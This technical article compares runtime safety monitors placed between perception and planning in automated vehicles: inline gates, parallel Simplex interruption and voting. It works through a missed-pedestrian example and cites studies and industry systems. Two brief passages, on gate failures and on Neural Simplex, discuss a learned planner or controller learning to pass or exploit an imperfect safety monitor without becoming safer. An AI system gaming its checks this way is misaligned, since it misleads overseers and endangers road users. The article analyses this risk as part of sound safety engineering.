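# Runtime safety monitors between perception and planning: inline gating, parallel interruption and ensemble voting compared

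## How perception, monitoring and planning fit together

A runtime safety monitor checks another component while a machine is operating and can trigger a protective response, such as braking. In automated cars, aircraft and robots, the component that most needs checking is often the perception model. This learned model, usually a deep neural network, turns sensor data into an estimate of the machine's surroundings. A planner uses that estimate to choose the next movements. If the estimate is wrong, even a planner that works correctly will choose movements based on the wrong surroundings.

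Testing before release cannot remove this risk. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give four reasons. A network learns from examples, so nobody writes down exactly what it should do. Engineers struggle to trace why it produced a given output. Sensor data varies in too many ways to test them all. Finally, networks can be wrong with high confidence. This is the best argument for a separate monitor, because the model's own output then gives no warning.

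Designers connect the monitor in three main ways. They can hold each output until the monitor approves it, pass outputs on while a parallel monitor can interrupt, or run several channels and act only on what enough of them agree on. These approaches differ largely in how they fit into the machine's cycle of sensing, planning and moving.

### One control cycle

An automated car repeats the same chain of steps many times a second. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a multi-channel driving architecture, describes a simple version of this chain. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver a frame of data. Perception software turns the frame into a world model, which contains the car's position, the objects around it, the free space and a prediction of how each object will move. The planner searches for a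 trajectory through that world model and sends steering and acceleration targets to low-level controllers, which drive the actuators. The chain then starts again with the next frame, which typically arrives 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 seconds after the last. A channel is a complete path from sensing to output that can work independently, and some cars have several.

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a 100 ms cycle covers 2 m per cycle. A pedestrian steps into its lane 40 m ahead, in daylight and in plain view of the camera, but the perception model misses them. The image is sharp and the network delivers its world model on schedule, but that world model shows an empty lane, so the planner holds the car's speed. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in 25 m, so braking must start within the next 15 m, or seven full cycles, ignoring any lag in the brakes.

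The longer a miss lasts, the more it matters. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the next frame, the car has 2 m less in which to stop. If the miss lasts a full second, the car has 20 m less and can no longer stop in time. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a similar pattern in its experiments, where permanent perception errors raised the odds of an accident by a factor of 3.86 and intermittent ones by a factor of 2.34.

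A case similar to the example occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the system repeatedly misclassified the victim and did not brake in time. The car's emergency braking was also switched off, and the safety driver was not paying attention.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

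The example car has a functional insufficiency, which is a dangerous limitation of a component that is working as built. Traditional safety engineering looks for faults, such as a flipped bit in memory or a deadlocked program, and has good tools for finding them, including error-correcting codes, watchdog timers that detect when a program stops responding, and duplicate hardware. These tools would find no fault as the car drove at the pedestrian, because nothing in it is broken.

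In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers insufficiencies. Engineers usually call the second standard SOTIF. An insufficiency can lie in the specification (it doesn't require detecting people lying on the road) or in the performance of the finished component (the detector misses a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge). *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes how an outside condition, such as glare or an unusual road user, triggers the insufficiency. The component then produces a wrong output, such as a missed object or a ghost object, which can lead to a hazard.

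Functional insufficiencies appear to be far more common than faults. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements, cases in which an automated test car dropped out of automated mode, from the 2021 reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They put the ratio of insufficiencies to faults at five to one. Hanselaar and colleagues, a team that shares several authors with Fu's, cite this finding and report that 69% of the investigated cases came from functional insufficiencies and 14% from faults. The remaining 17% presumably consists of disengagements that the system triggered correctly and without danger, plus reports too vague to classify.

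Companies wrote the reports in their own words, some in far more detail than others, and the researchers counted a fault only where a report clearly claimed one, which may understate the share of faults. A disengagement is also a poor proxy for danger. California has since dropped the reporting requirement because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The 69% therefore describes why test cars left automated mode in one state in one year, not the share of crashes that insufficiencies cause.

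Fu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on companies' wording. They watched 32 public videos of road tests, a little over ten hours of driving with nine brands of system, and compared the street with the car's display. They found 71 scenarios with wrong outputs. The researchers judged that 62 of them could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. The cars gave no sign of an internal fault in any of these. Ten hours is a small sample, and people may well upload their more eventful drives, but a monitor that checked only for broken hardware would have raised no alarms.

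An insufficiency is hard to detect because the car has no correct answer to check its estimates against. In road tests, a human driver provides a rough one. Without the driver, the car can only compare one imperfect estimate with another, and Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a disagreement between two estimates does not show which is wrong, or whether both are.

### What a monitor reads and what it tests for

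Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by the signal they work on. Monitors that work on the model's input can compute the brightness and noise of the raw image, or run it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds familiar images well but unfamiliar ones badly. These monitors are good at catching fog, water drops and failing cameras, but they don't take into account the particular network they protect. An input monitor would probably accept the image of the pedestrian in the example, because it is a clear daylight image.

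A monitor can also read the network's internal activations, the values in its hidden layers, and compare them with values recorded on training images. This signal reflects how the network handled the specific image. However, researchers have not settled on which layer to read, and reading many layers takes computing time.

The perception model's output is the easiest thing for a monitor to read. Each detection comes with a confidence score, and the monitor can reject detections with low scores or look for objects that appear and disappear between frames. The score doesn't help with the missed pedestrian, because there is no detection to score. Comparing frames can help, but only if the model detected the pedestrian in at least one earlier frame.

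Separate sensors offer the most direct evidence of a perception error. If a lidar detects something the size of a person in a lane that the camera network marked as empty, one of the two is wrong, and a cautious designer will have the vehicle brake before working out which. Researchers have used lidar to check a network that marks out the road surface, and a second camera to find objects that a detector missed. The method works for checking geometry, but it can't determine whether a traffic light is red.

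Monitors also differ in what they check for in these signals. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines three tests and evaluates them on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The simplest test is whether the machine has left its intended operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the runway detector, the aircraft must be inside a defined approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, and rolling no more than 10 degrees to either side. A monitor can check these limits using position and attitude sensors, without analyzing the image, and engineers can verify this kind of rule.

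A different test checks for out-of-distribution data, meaning images unlike those the network trained on. The team measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and raised an alarm if any of these fell in the extreme tails of its distribution in the training data.

The remaining test, which the paper calls out-of-model-scope monitoring, checks for signs that the network is wrong about an input, whether or not the input is familiar. For the runway detector, the team recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output whenever it made a correct detection, and flagged later detections whose values fell outside the recorded ranges. This test can run only after the model has processed at least part of the image, while the other two can run beforehand.

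Many monitors use unfamiliarity as a proxy for error. Dario and colleagues stress that this proxy is rough, because a network can handle an image unlike anything in its training set and then fail on an ordinary one. The missed pedestrian looks like a failure on an ordinary image. The car is where it should be and the scene is unremarkable, so only a test for model error is likely to catch the miss.

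Even the test of operating conditions can go wrong on real roads. In March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an engineering analysis of Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FSD relies on cameras and has a system to detect when their view degrades. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, concerns that system's potential failure to notice poor visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* counts nine incidents that may be connected, one of them fatal, and quotes the agency as saying that in several crashes FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". If the agency's concern proves right, the monitor failed to detect that perception was too impaired to track the car ahead.

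### Before the planner or after it

A monitor can sit before or after the planner. A world-model check comes between perception and planning and tests whether the estimate of the surroundings is right. A plan check comes after the planner and tests whether the finished trajectory is safe.

Most driving architectures in the literature rely on plan checks. Hanselaar and colleagues survey five designs for handling insufficiencies. All five test the planner's output, and only one also triggers an alarm when two world models disagree. Evidence about one kind of check may not apply to the other, because a plan check can miss a hazard that is absent from the world model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for instance, sets the distance a car must keep from each object in its world model, and the car brakes if a plan would break that rule. In the example, the world model shows an empty lane, so the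 plan keeps every required distance and passes the check.

A plan check that uses the planner's own world model cannot detect errors in that model. The usual remedy is to give the check a second, simpler world model. If the second model contains a pedestrian that the planner's model missed, a trajectory that would hit the pedestrian fails the check, which catches the perception error indirectly.

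Other plan checks look for different problems. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) rejects driving commands that it predicts will violate safety or make the mission impossible, and the paper's experiments inject faulty commands. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) checks whether the trajectory from a driving model that uses images and text agrees with the navigation instruction. Good results from either paper are not evidence that its monitor would catch a pedestrian that perception missed.

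A world-model check catches errors earlier, before the planner has used them, but it also catches errors that may not affect driving. Ferreira and colleagues note that if a network mistakes a tree for a street lamp, the car may drive exactly as it would have anyway. Two perception systems of different design will constantly disagree over such details, and a monitor that reacts to each disagreement will keep stopping the car. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* sets the goal as catching failures that endanger the vehicle's current plan, early enough for a safe recovery. By that standard, a plan check with an independent world model is the more relevant test, although it can't run until the planner has produced a plan.

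### Who waits for whom

The three patterns can sit in either place. What separates them is who waits for whom.

| Pattern | Who waits | The missed pedestrian, with a world-model check |
|---|---|---|
| Inline gating | The next stage waits for the monitor | The planner receives the empty-lane world model only if the monitor approves it |
| Parallel interruption | Nobody waits, and the monitor has to catch up | The planner uses the empty-lane world model at once; the monitor may order braking some cycles later |
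| Ensemble voting | The decision rule waits for enough channels | The car acts on what, say, two channels out of three report about the lane |

In software terms, inline gating is synchronous blocking. Dario and colleagues arranged their runway monitors this way, in series. Each image had to pass the test of operating conditions and then the test for unfamiliar input before it reached the network, and the network's output had to pass the test for model error.

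Parallel interruption is asynchronous. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction for robots between guardrails that can veto a proposed action and supervision that runs during execution. Such supervision can fail in three ways: the condition it checks may not cover the failure, it may detect the violation late, or recovery may no longer be possible by the time it detects the violation.

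Ensemble voting has long been used in aviation, commonly with three redundant units and a majority rule. It overlaps with inline gating and parallel interruption, since the planner can either wait for the vote or run at the same time.

In any of these patterns, a monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It raises a false alarm when it flags a safe output, and it misses an error when it accepts an unsafe one. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here, because perception researchers use them for ghost objects and missed objects, which are the detector's mistakes, not the monitor's. Rates per frame can also mislead, because a low rate can still mean frequent alarms. At ten frames a second, a monitor that flags 1% of safe frames raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

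After an alarm, a simpler controller or a stored plan takes over as a fallback. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes this as handing control to a less capable but safe system, and lists a human operator as an alternative. In a car, the fallback often carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, to bring the vehicle to a state of acceptably low risk.

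Each such stop reduces availability, the share of time, or of test runs, in which the machine can carry on with its task. A monitor that rejected every frame would never miss an error, but the car could never drive. Ferreira and colleagues therefore ask that a monitor keep the system out of dangerous states, preserve high availability, and run within the machine's spare time and hardware.

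## Inline gating, where nothing passes until it is checked

Engineers who favour inline gates want a shorter safety argument. Because no unchecked output reaches the next stage, they can show that the gate recognises dangerous proposals and that the fallback is safe when the gate rejects one, rather than having to show that a large learned planner never proposes anything dangerous.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) gives this argument its best experimental support. Its gate tests each planned trajectory for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules, and supplies a fallback for critical situations. In tests on urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that had no information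 about other road users. A gate like this doesn't depend on how the planner works, and *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) describes its gate as easy to add to existing planners.

However, only the planner was blind in that test. The gate must have had the positions of the other road users, or it could not have rejected anything. The missed pedestrian from the earlier example is a harder case, because the error is in the world model, and a gate may use the same model.

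### From arrival to release

Autoware, an open-source software stack for automated driving, uses its *Planning Validator* as a gate. The validator is the last module in the planning component, and every trajectory goes through it before reaching the controls. One checker tests the trajectory's age, another tests its shape, and two more check for collisions at intersections and with vehicles coming from behind. The shape rules, in the *Trajectory Checker*, include limits on the distance between neighbouring points and on how far the trajectory may jump from one cycle to the next. These rules catch a malfunctioning planner, but a smooth, up-to-date trajectory through an undetected pedestrian on an open road would pass every check. Autoware keeps the validator running when users replace the rule-based planner with a learned one.

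After the check, the gate can release the output, reject it and send nothing, correct it (for instance by capping the acceleration), or resend the last output it accepted. Resending covers a single bad cycle without any visible effect on the driving.

A check may run long or never finish, so the gate also needs a timeout, after which the next stage stops waiting for a result. Without one, a hung gate leaves the car with no new plan. If the timeout is too short, checks that are merely slow count as failures. A separate limit applies to the age of the data. Autoware's validator, for example, discards traffic-light information more than 0.5 seconds old.

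When the deadline passes without a verdict, the gate can fail closed, which blocks the output, or fail open, which lets it through unchecked. The same choice applies when a check rejects the output. Failing open gives up the main advantage of the design, since an unchecked or rejected output reaches the next stage. Failing closed keeps that advantage, but if a car is moving at 20 m/s when its controls stop receiving trajectories, something else has to bring it safely to a stop.

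Autoware's validator fails open by default. When it finds a trajectory invalid, it publishes the trajectory unchanged and reports the error in the diagnostics. This is presumably so that developers don't have the car stop for every badly tuned threshold. With default settings, the validator therefore sits inline but does not block invalid trajectories. If another component reads the diagnostics and stops the car, the result is closer to parallel interruption.

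The options are easy to confuse because the documentation numbers them in two ways. In the introductory text, option 1 stops publishing and option 2 repeats the last valid trajectory. In the parameter list, option 1 repeats the last valid trajectory and option 2 does so with a soft stop. An engineer who sets option 1 to block bad trajectories may get an old trajectory instead.

### Three gates and one missed pedestrian

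The simplest gate tests the plan against the main world model, the one the planner used. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) works this way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at the driver-assistance company Mobileye as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

Their rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, may even accelerate during that time, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The gap has to be large enough that the cars still don't touch:

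$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time. b_min is the rear car's guaranteed minimum braking, and b_max is the front car's assumed maximum braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

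Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². These values are only for illustration; Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to set them. The rear car covers 10.25 m before it starts braking and 44.1 m while braking, or 54.35 m in all. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is the difference, 29.35 m.

If the gap falls below that, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after the response time until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The gate can keep the computation small by applying the rule to each object separately and enforcing the strictest result. A higher b_max covers harder braking by the front car but requires a larger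 gap. In the limit, the required gap grows to 54.35 m, as if every car ahead were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally.

If we treat the pedestrian as a stationary object, the last term disappears, and the car needs 54.35 m but has only 40 m. The rule would reject a plan to hold speed, but the gate never applies the rule to the pedestrian, who is missing from the world model. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors rely on redundant sensing to handle such errors, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. Hanselaar and colleagues consider gates with a single world model and no backup planner more suitable for low-speed vehicles in controlled surroundings.

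A gate with its own world model can catch the error if that model contains the pedestrian. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes such a gate. The main system plans a trajectory, while a simpler monitor processes sensor data separately and works out where the road is free. A small checker forwards the trajectory to the actuators only if all of it lies inside the free space the monitor found. Otherwise, the checker sends an empty trajectory and the car switches to a backup system.

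A simpler monitor is usually less precise. If it overestimates a parked car's width by half a metre, it will reject a trajectory that passes the car safely. Mehmed and his co-authors point out that such false alarms can be dangerous, because a driver behind may not expect the sudden braking.

Their remedy is a gate that shares its free space with the planner in advance. The planner may use only the space that is free in both world models, and the checker still tests the finished trajectory against the monitor's own estimate. If the monitor's world model contains the pedestrian, the planner would find the lane blocked and could brake or steer around them without triggering an alarm. The planner also drives around ghost objects that exist only in the monitor's world model, which makes the ride somewhat less comfortable but avoids an emergency stop. In simulations by Hanselaar and colleagues,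 this gate kept the car going past objects that only the main world model had missed, but it could not prevent a collision when both models missed them.

Mehmed and colleagues also use a model checker to prove that this design has no false alarms as long as the planner and monitor both work correctly. The proof treats free space and trajectories as abstract symbols with no geometry, and it assumes that when both components work correctly, the planner always has a trajectory that fits both free spaces. It supports the claim that sharing free space reduces needless stops, but it doesn't cover missed errors, such as the monitor failing to detect the pedestrian.

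### Checking the world model before planning

These three gates all sit after the planner, but a designer can also test perception output before planning starts. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues at Intel Labs built a lightweight check for this, described in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021). They designed it to run on separate hardware beside the main perception system, but its result could also control a gate.

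One part of the check divides the surroundings into a grid of half-metre cells and marks those where lidar points show an obstacle. An object in the world model with no occupied cells under it is probably a ghost. An occupied cell that no object covers suggests a missed object, and this is the test that could find the pedestrian. The other part compares each object's successive positions and speeds, without using sensor data, and flags any that imply an impossible turn, an acceleration beyond 7 m/s², or a jump that the object's speed can't explain.

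The team took correct object lists from a driving simulator, inserted errors and counted how many the check found. The lidar part caught more than 90% of lasting position errors once they reached 0.7 m, and it raised no false alarms until the researchers added position noise of more than about 0.3 m. Recall levelled off near 90% in busier scenes and on real lidar recordings, mainly because some objects were hidden from the sensor. The two parts together took about 30 ms on a low-power processor of the kind that can meet automotive safety standards. The experiments didn't test missed objects, which the group had studied with an earlier, heavier monitor.

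The check found sudden speed errors above 2 m/s, but it reliably found permanent ones only above 6 m/s, twice the size the team considered critical. An undetected speed error could make a later RSS gate accept too small a gap. For example, if the front car is doing 15 m/s but perception keeps reporting 20 m/s, the gate would accept a gap of 29 m when about 40 m is required. The check could miss this error because 5 m/s is below the 6 m/s threshold.

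Detecting such an error still leaves the question of what to send to the planner. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (September 2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra replace the suspect estimate with a cautious one instead of rejecting it. Before deployment, they train a Bayesian neural network on pairs of perception estimates and true states. The network's weights are probability distributions, so querying it repeatedly with the same estimate gives a set of states the car might really be in. At runtime, the method picks the riskiest state in that set from which safe control is still possible, such as the one closest to the car ahead, and the controller acts on that state.

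The method guarantees that the car stays safe if the true state is always in the set and the controller is safe when perception is perfect. The reasoning is that an action that is safe in the riskiest possible state is also safe in the true state, which is less risky.

The tests simulated cruise control with lane keeping in 54 combinations of three road layouts, six weather settings and three steering controllers. Perception came from LaneNet, which finds lane markings, and YOLOv8n, a small object detector from 2023. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 runs. With the real detectors, it crashed or left its lane in 45, which were all the runs in the five bad-weather settings. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%), and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

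Miao and his co-authors trace the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was outside the predicted set. On scenarios the network had not trained on, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the condition for the guarantee often fails. The choice of controller also seems to matter, since nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller and none involved the one based on simple kinematics.

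The advantage of correction over rejection is that the planner always receives something and the car rarely has to stop. But Miao and colleagues correct only values that perception already reports, namely the distance to the car ahead, the offset from the lane centre and the heading, so their method cannot correct for a pedestrian missing from the output. The method also gives no alarm when the predicted set is wrong, because the controller still receives a value that looks normal.

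### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo reports that its robotaxis also check every proposed trajectory. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a generative model that produces the trajectories and a separate onboard validation layer that verifies them. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the layer as independent and AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning. The layer tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

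This is good evidence that a company with a large driverless fleet considers such a check necessary, but much weaker evidence about how well the check works. Waymo doesn't disclose how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how long the check takes, or what the car does after a rejection. It is also unclear whether trajectories wait for approval, so the layer could be an inline gate or a fast parallel monitor.

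The biggest gap is that Waymo calls the layer "independent" without stating whether it has its own sensors or world model. In the December account, the same part of the driving model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals to locate road users, it could miss the pedestrian for the same reason the planner did. Waymo warns that a driver without a discerning critic risks "grading its own homework", though it was writing about the system that evaluates its driving logs and simulations.

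The company also has a commercial reason to present the layer as essential. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into steering commands, could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a head start. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers the whole system, and outsiders can't tell how much the validation layer contributes.

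### When the gate itself fails

Every command passes through the gate, so a crash in the gate can cut off a working planner. Mehmed and colleagues document this case. They assume that a failed gate stops sending output and that the car then switches to its backup, but they argue for this only informally and leave it out of the formal proof. The switch works only if the backup can reach the actuators without going through the failed gate.

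Autoware's design suggests that the same gate can fail open on a rejection and closed on a crash, although its documentation doesn't discuss this. By default, the validator still publishes trajectories that it has examined and found invalid, but it can't publish anything if its process crashes. A designer who had considered only rejections would have no fallback ready for a crash.

Repeated rejection can also leave the car without a plan. Hanselaar and his co-authors list the lack of a clear fallback as a known disadvantage of gates that only withhold a bad trajectory. They also acknowledge that in their own multi-channel design, sometimes no motion may count as safe enough and the vehicle can't move. Sending the planner the reason for each rejection helps it find an alternative, if there is one.

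Free-space intersection can leave no usable trajectory even when every component works as designed. For example, a 2 m wide car can fit through a 2.8 m gap between a parked van and a wall. If the monitor draws each obstacle half a metre too far into the gap, only 1.8 m remains and no trajectory fits. This example is hypothetical, but it conflicts with the assumption in Mehmed's proof that an empty intersection means something has failed.

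A subtler problem is old data that once passed the check. Autoware limits the age of incoming data, but repeating the last valid trajectory reintroduces the problem. Suppose the gate detects the pedestrian and correctly rejects the new plan. The last valid trajectory dates from just before the pedestrian stepped out, so repeating it would probably steer the car into them. Autoware's soft stop would not help much, because its default deceleration of 1 m/s² takes 200 m to stop a car from 20 m/s, and the pedestrian is 40 m away. Reusing a trajectory makes sense during a brief planner glitch, but for a new obstacle the gate needs a fallback that it has checked against the current world model.

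Finally, a planner might learn to satisfy the gate without becoming safer. If engineers reward it in training for plans that pass, it can improve its score either by driving more safely or by finding dangerous plans that the gate misses. After enough training, a low rejection rate would no longer show that the plans are safe. None of the work on these gates reports this happening in a car, so the risk is still theoretical. It could arise in a system like Waymo's, which trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation. Waymo's December account describes the structured data in the model as useful both for safety validation on board and for feedback during training, but doesn't disclose whether validation and training use the same tests.

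Hanselaar and colleagues identify a related risk in free-space intersection, that engineers end up developing the two world models together. The planner then comes to depend on the monitor's estimate. A team could tune the main detector on drives where the monitor was filling the detector's gaps, and see few rejections to warn them. Regularly testing the main system without the monitor's free space would expose those gaps, as would keeping some of the gate's tests out of the planner's training.

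## Parallel interruption, where the system runs until the monitor objects

The most obvious advantage of parallel interruption over a gate is that it adds no delay to normal driving, because the planner's output goes straight to the controls. At 20 m/s, a gate that takes 50 ms adds a metre to the car's reaction distance in every cycle, including the vast majority in which nothing is wrong. A parallel monitor can also have its own sensors and computer, so a fault in the main system needn't disable it.

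Engineers can also replace the main model without redesigning the protection. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) put a parallel safety layer around Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The layer needed only access to Apollo's intermediate results and control commands. Developers keep retraining perception models, so a safety argument that still holds for the next version is very useful.

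The drawback is that the machine acts on unchecked output until the monitor objects. The design works only if the fallback can still bring the machine to safety at that point. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, makes this condition a rule.

### When to switch

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a switch, or decision module, that chooses which one is in control. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified. The baseline controller does less, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over early enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of such designs, gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline controller performs a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

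"Early enough" has an exact meaning. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define a recoverable region R, the set of states from which the baseline controller can always keep the machine safe. Let s be the machine's state, a the advanced controller's command and f(s, a) the state one time step later. Let β(s) be the baseline controller's command and U the set of unsafe states. R is then the largest set for which

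$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \varnothing$$

The switch must hand over to the baseline controller whenever the advanced controller's command would take the machine out of R:

$$f(s, a) \notin R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{switch}(s, a)$$

The implication runs one way, so the switch may act too early but never too late.

If the example car's baseline controller simply brakes hard, the car is in the recoverable region while the pedestrian is farther away than the car's 25 m stopping distance. After seven cycles the gap is 26 m, and one more cycle at the same speed would reduce it to 24 m, so the switch has to act at 26 m.

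Phan and colleagues list several ways to evaluate the condition, and the choice affects whether commands have to wait for the check. If the switch simulates each command before the machine carries it out, the command has to wait, and the result is close to an inline gate. The switch can instead shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one step, and act as soon as the machine leaves the smaller region. Commands can then flow without waiting, because the switch needs to monitor only the state. This causes some needless switching, because the smaller region allows for the worst command the advanced controller could have sent.

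### Black-Box Simplex and Neural Simplex

The original design depends on a proof that the baseline controller is safe, which is hard to produce for machines with nonlinear dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines under computer control. In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes one command and the baseline controller extends it into a complete plan. The plan must end in something the machine can safely do forever, such as standing still.

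The decision module then simulates the plan or, if there is uncertainty, computes every state the plan could lead to. If all the resulting states are safe, the new plan replaces the stored one and the machine carries out the new plan's first command. If the new plan fails the check or the check runs out of time, the machine carries out the next command from the stored plan.

The safety proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe stored plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers produce. A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states when the advanced controller keeps full control. All its commands must be recoverable, the baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the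 decision module must accept every safe plan.

Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards the same point, with neural networks as an imperfect baseline controller. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex, the closest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but Black-Box Simplex interfered less with the aircraft's direct routes, letting them come within 1,600 feet of each other, while the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. In a separate test with 12 robots crossing a circle, the decision module rejected ten proposals and every robot still reached its target.

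Strictly speaking, Black-Box Simplex is an inline gate, because the machine receives only commands from plans that have passed the check. A parallel design can still use its method of keeping an already checked plan as a fallback. The proof also needs an accurate model of the system, which for a car includes whatever other road users might do. A plan stored just before the pedestrian stepped out is safe only if the model allowed for that possibility.

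The variants also differ in whether and how control returns to the advanced controller. In the traditional design, according to Phan and colleagues, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a single alarm would end a robotaxi's trip. In Black-Box Simplex, control returns as soon as a new plan passes the check. Neural Simplex retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller drives. The network keeps computing commands, which the machine doesn't carry out, and the training penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. Control returns once the system meets a stricter condition than the one for taking control away.

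Phan and colleagues trained neural controllers to balance an inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms. When they replaced each dangerous action with a safe one and trained on the replacement, the finished controllers produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When they kept the dangerous action as a training example and penalised it, the controllers produced no unrecoverable actions in 1,000 runs. A controller apparently doesn't learn to avoid danger if the monitor always replaces its dangerous actions without a penalty. However, if the monitor misses some dangerous actions, the controller could learn to exploit the gaps, as a planner could with an imperfect gate.

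### Perception Simplex

Neither variant solves the problem of the missed pedestrian. Phan and colleagues, for instance, assume that both controllers know the machine's full state.

Bansal and colleagues apply Simplex to perception. They reviewed four fatal crashes under automated control that have public investigation reports, including the 2018 Uber crash. In each case, the car either failed to detect an obstacle in its path or disregarded it. Their monitor therefore looks only for obstacles that the main perception system has missed.

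This narrow aim makes the task much simpler. Avoiding an object requires knowing its distance, but not what it is or what is hidden behind it, and its height matters only if the car might fit underneath. Underestimating the distance makes the ride less comfortable, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the detector needs a strict limit on how far it can overestimate.

A classical algorithm can do this job, and engineers can work out in advance what it will detect, which they can't yet do for a deep network. The team chose lidar because its distance error grows linearly with range, while a stereo camera's grows quadratically. They chose an algorithm called Depth Clustering because it is deterministic and has a fast public version that takes about 40 ms on one core of an embedded processor.

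A rotating lidar sends out a vertical fan of beams. The algorithm moves up each column of returned points, starting with one on the road, and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. The algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

The team's "detectability model" predicts when this will happen. At distance D, a beam that leaves a sensor of height H_L at an angle ξ_r below the horizontal has the height

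$$H_r(D) = H_L - D\tan\xi_r$$

The algorithm always detects an obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit, because the slope between the two points is vertical. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the slope from the last point on the road has to exceed the threshold for the algorithm to detect it. Beams spread apart with distance, so obstacles farther away generally have to be taller to be detected. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the required height stays below half a metre out to 75 m. Bansal and colleagues extend the model to sloping roads, obstacles with a gap underneath, and sensor noise.

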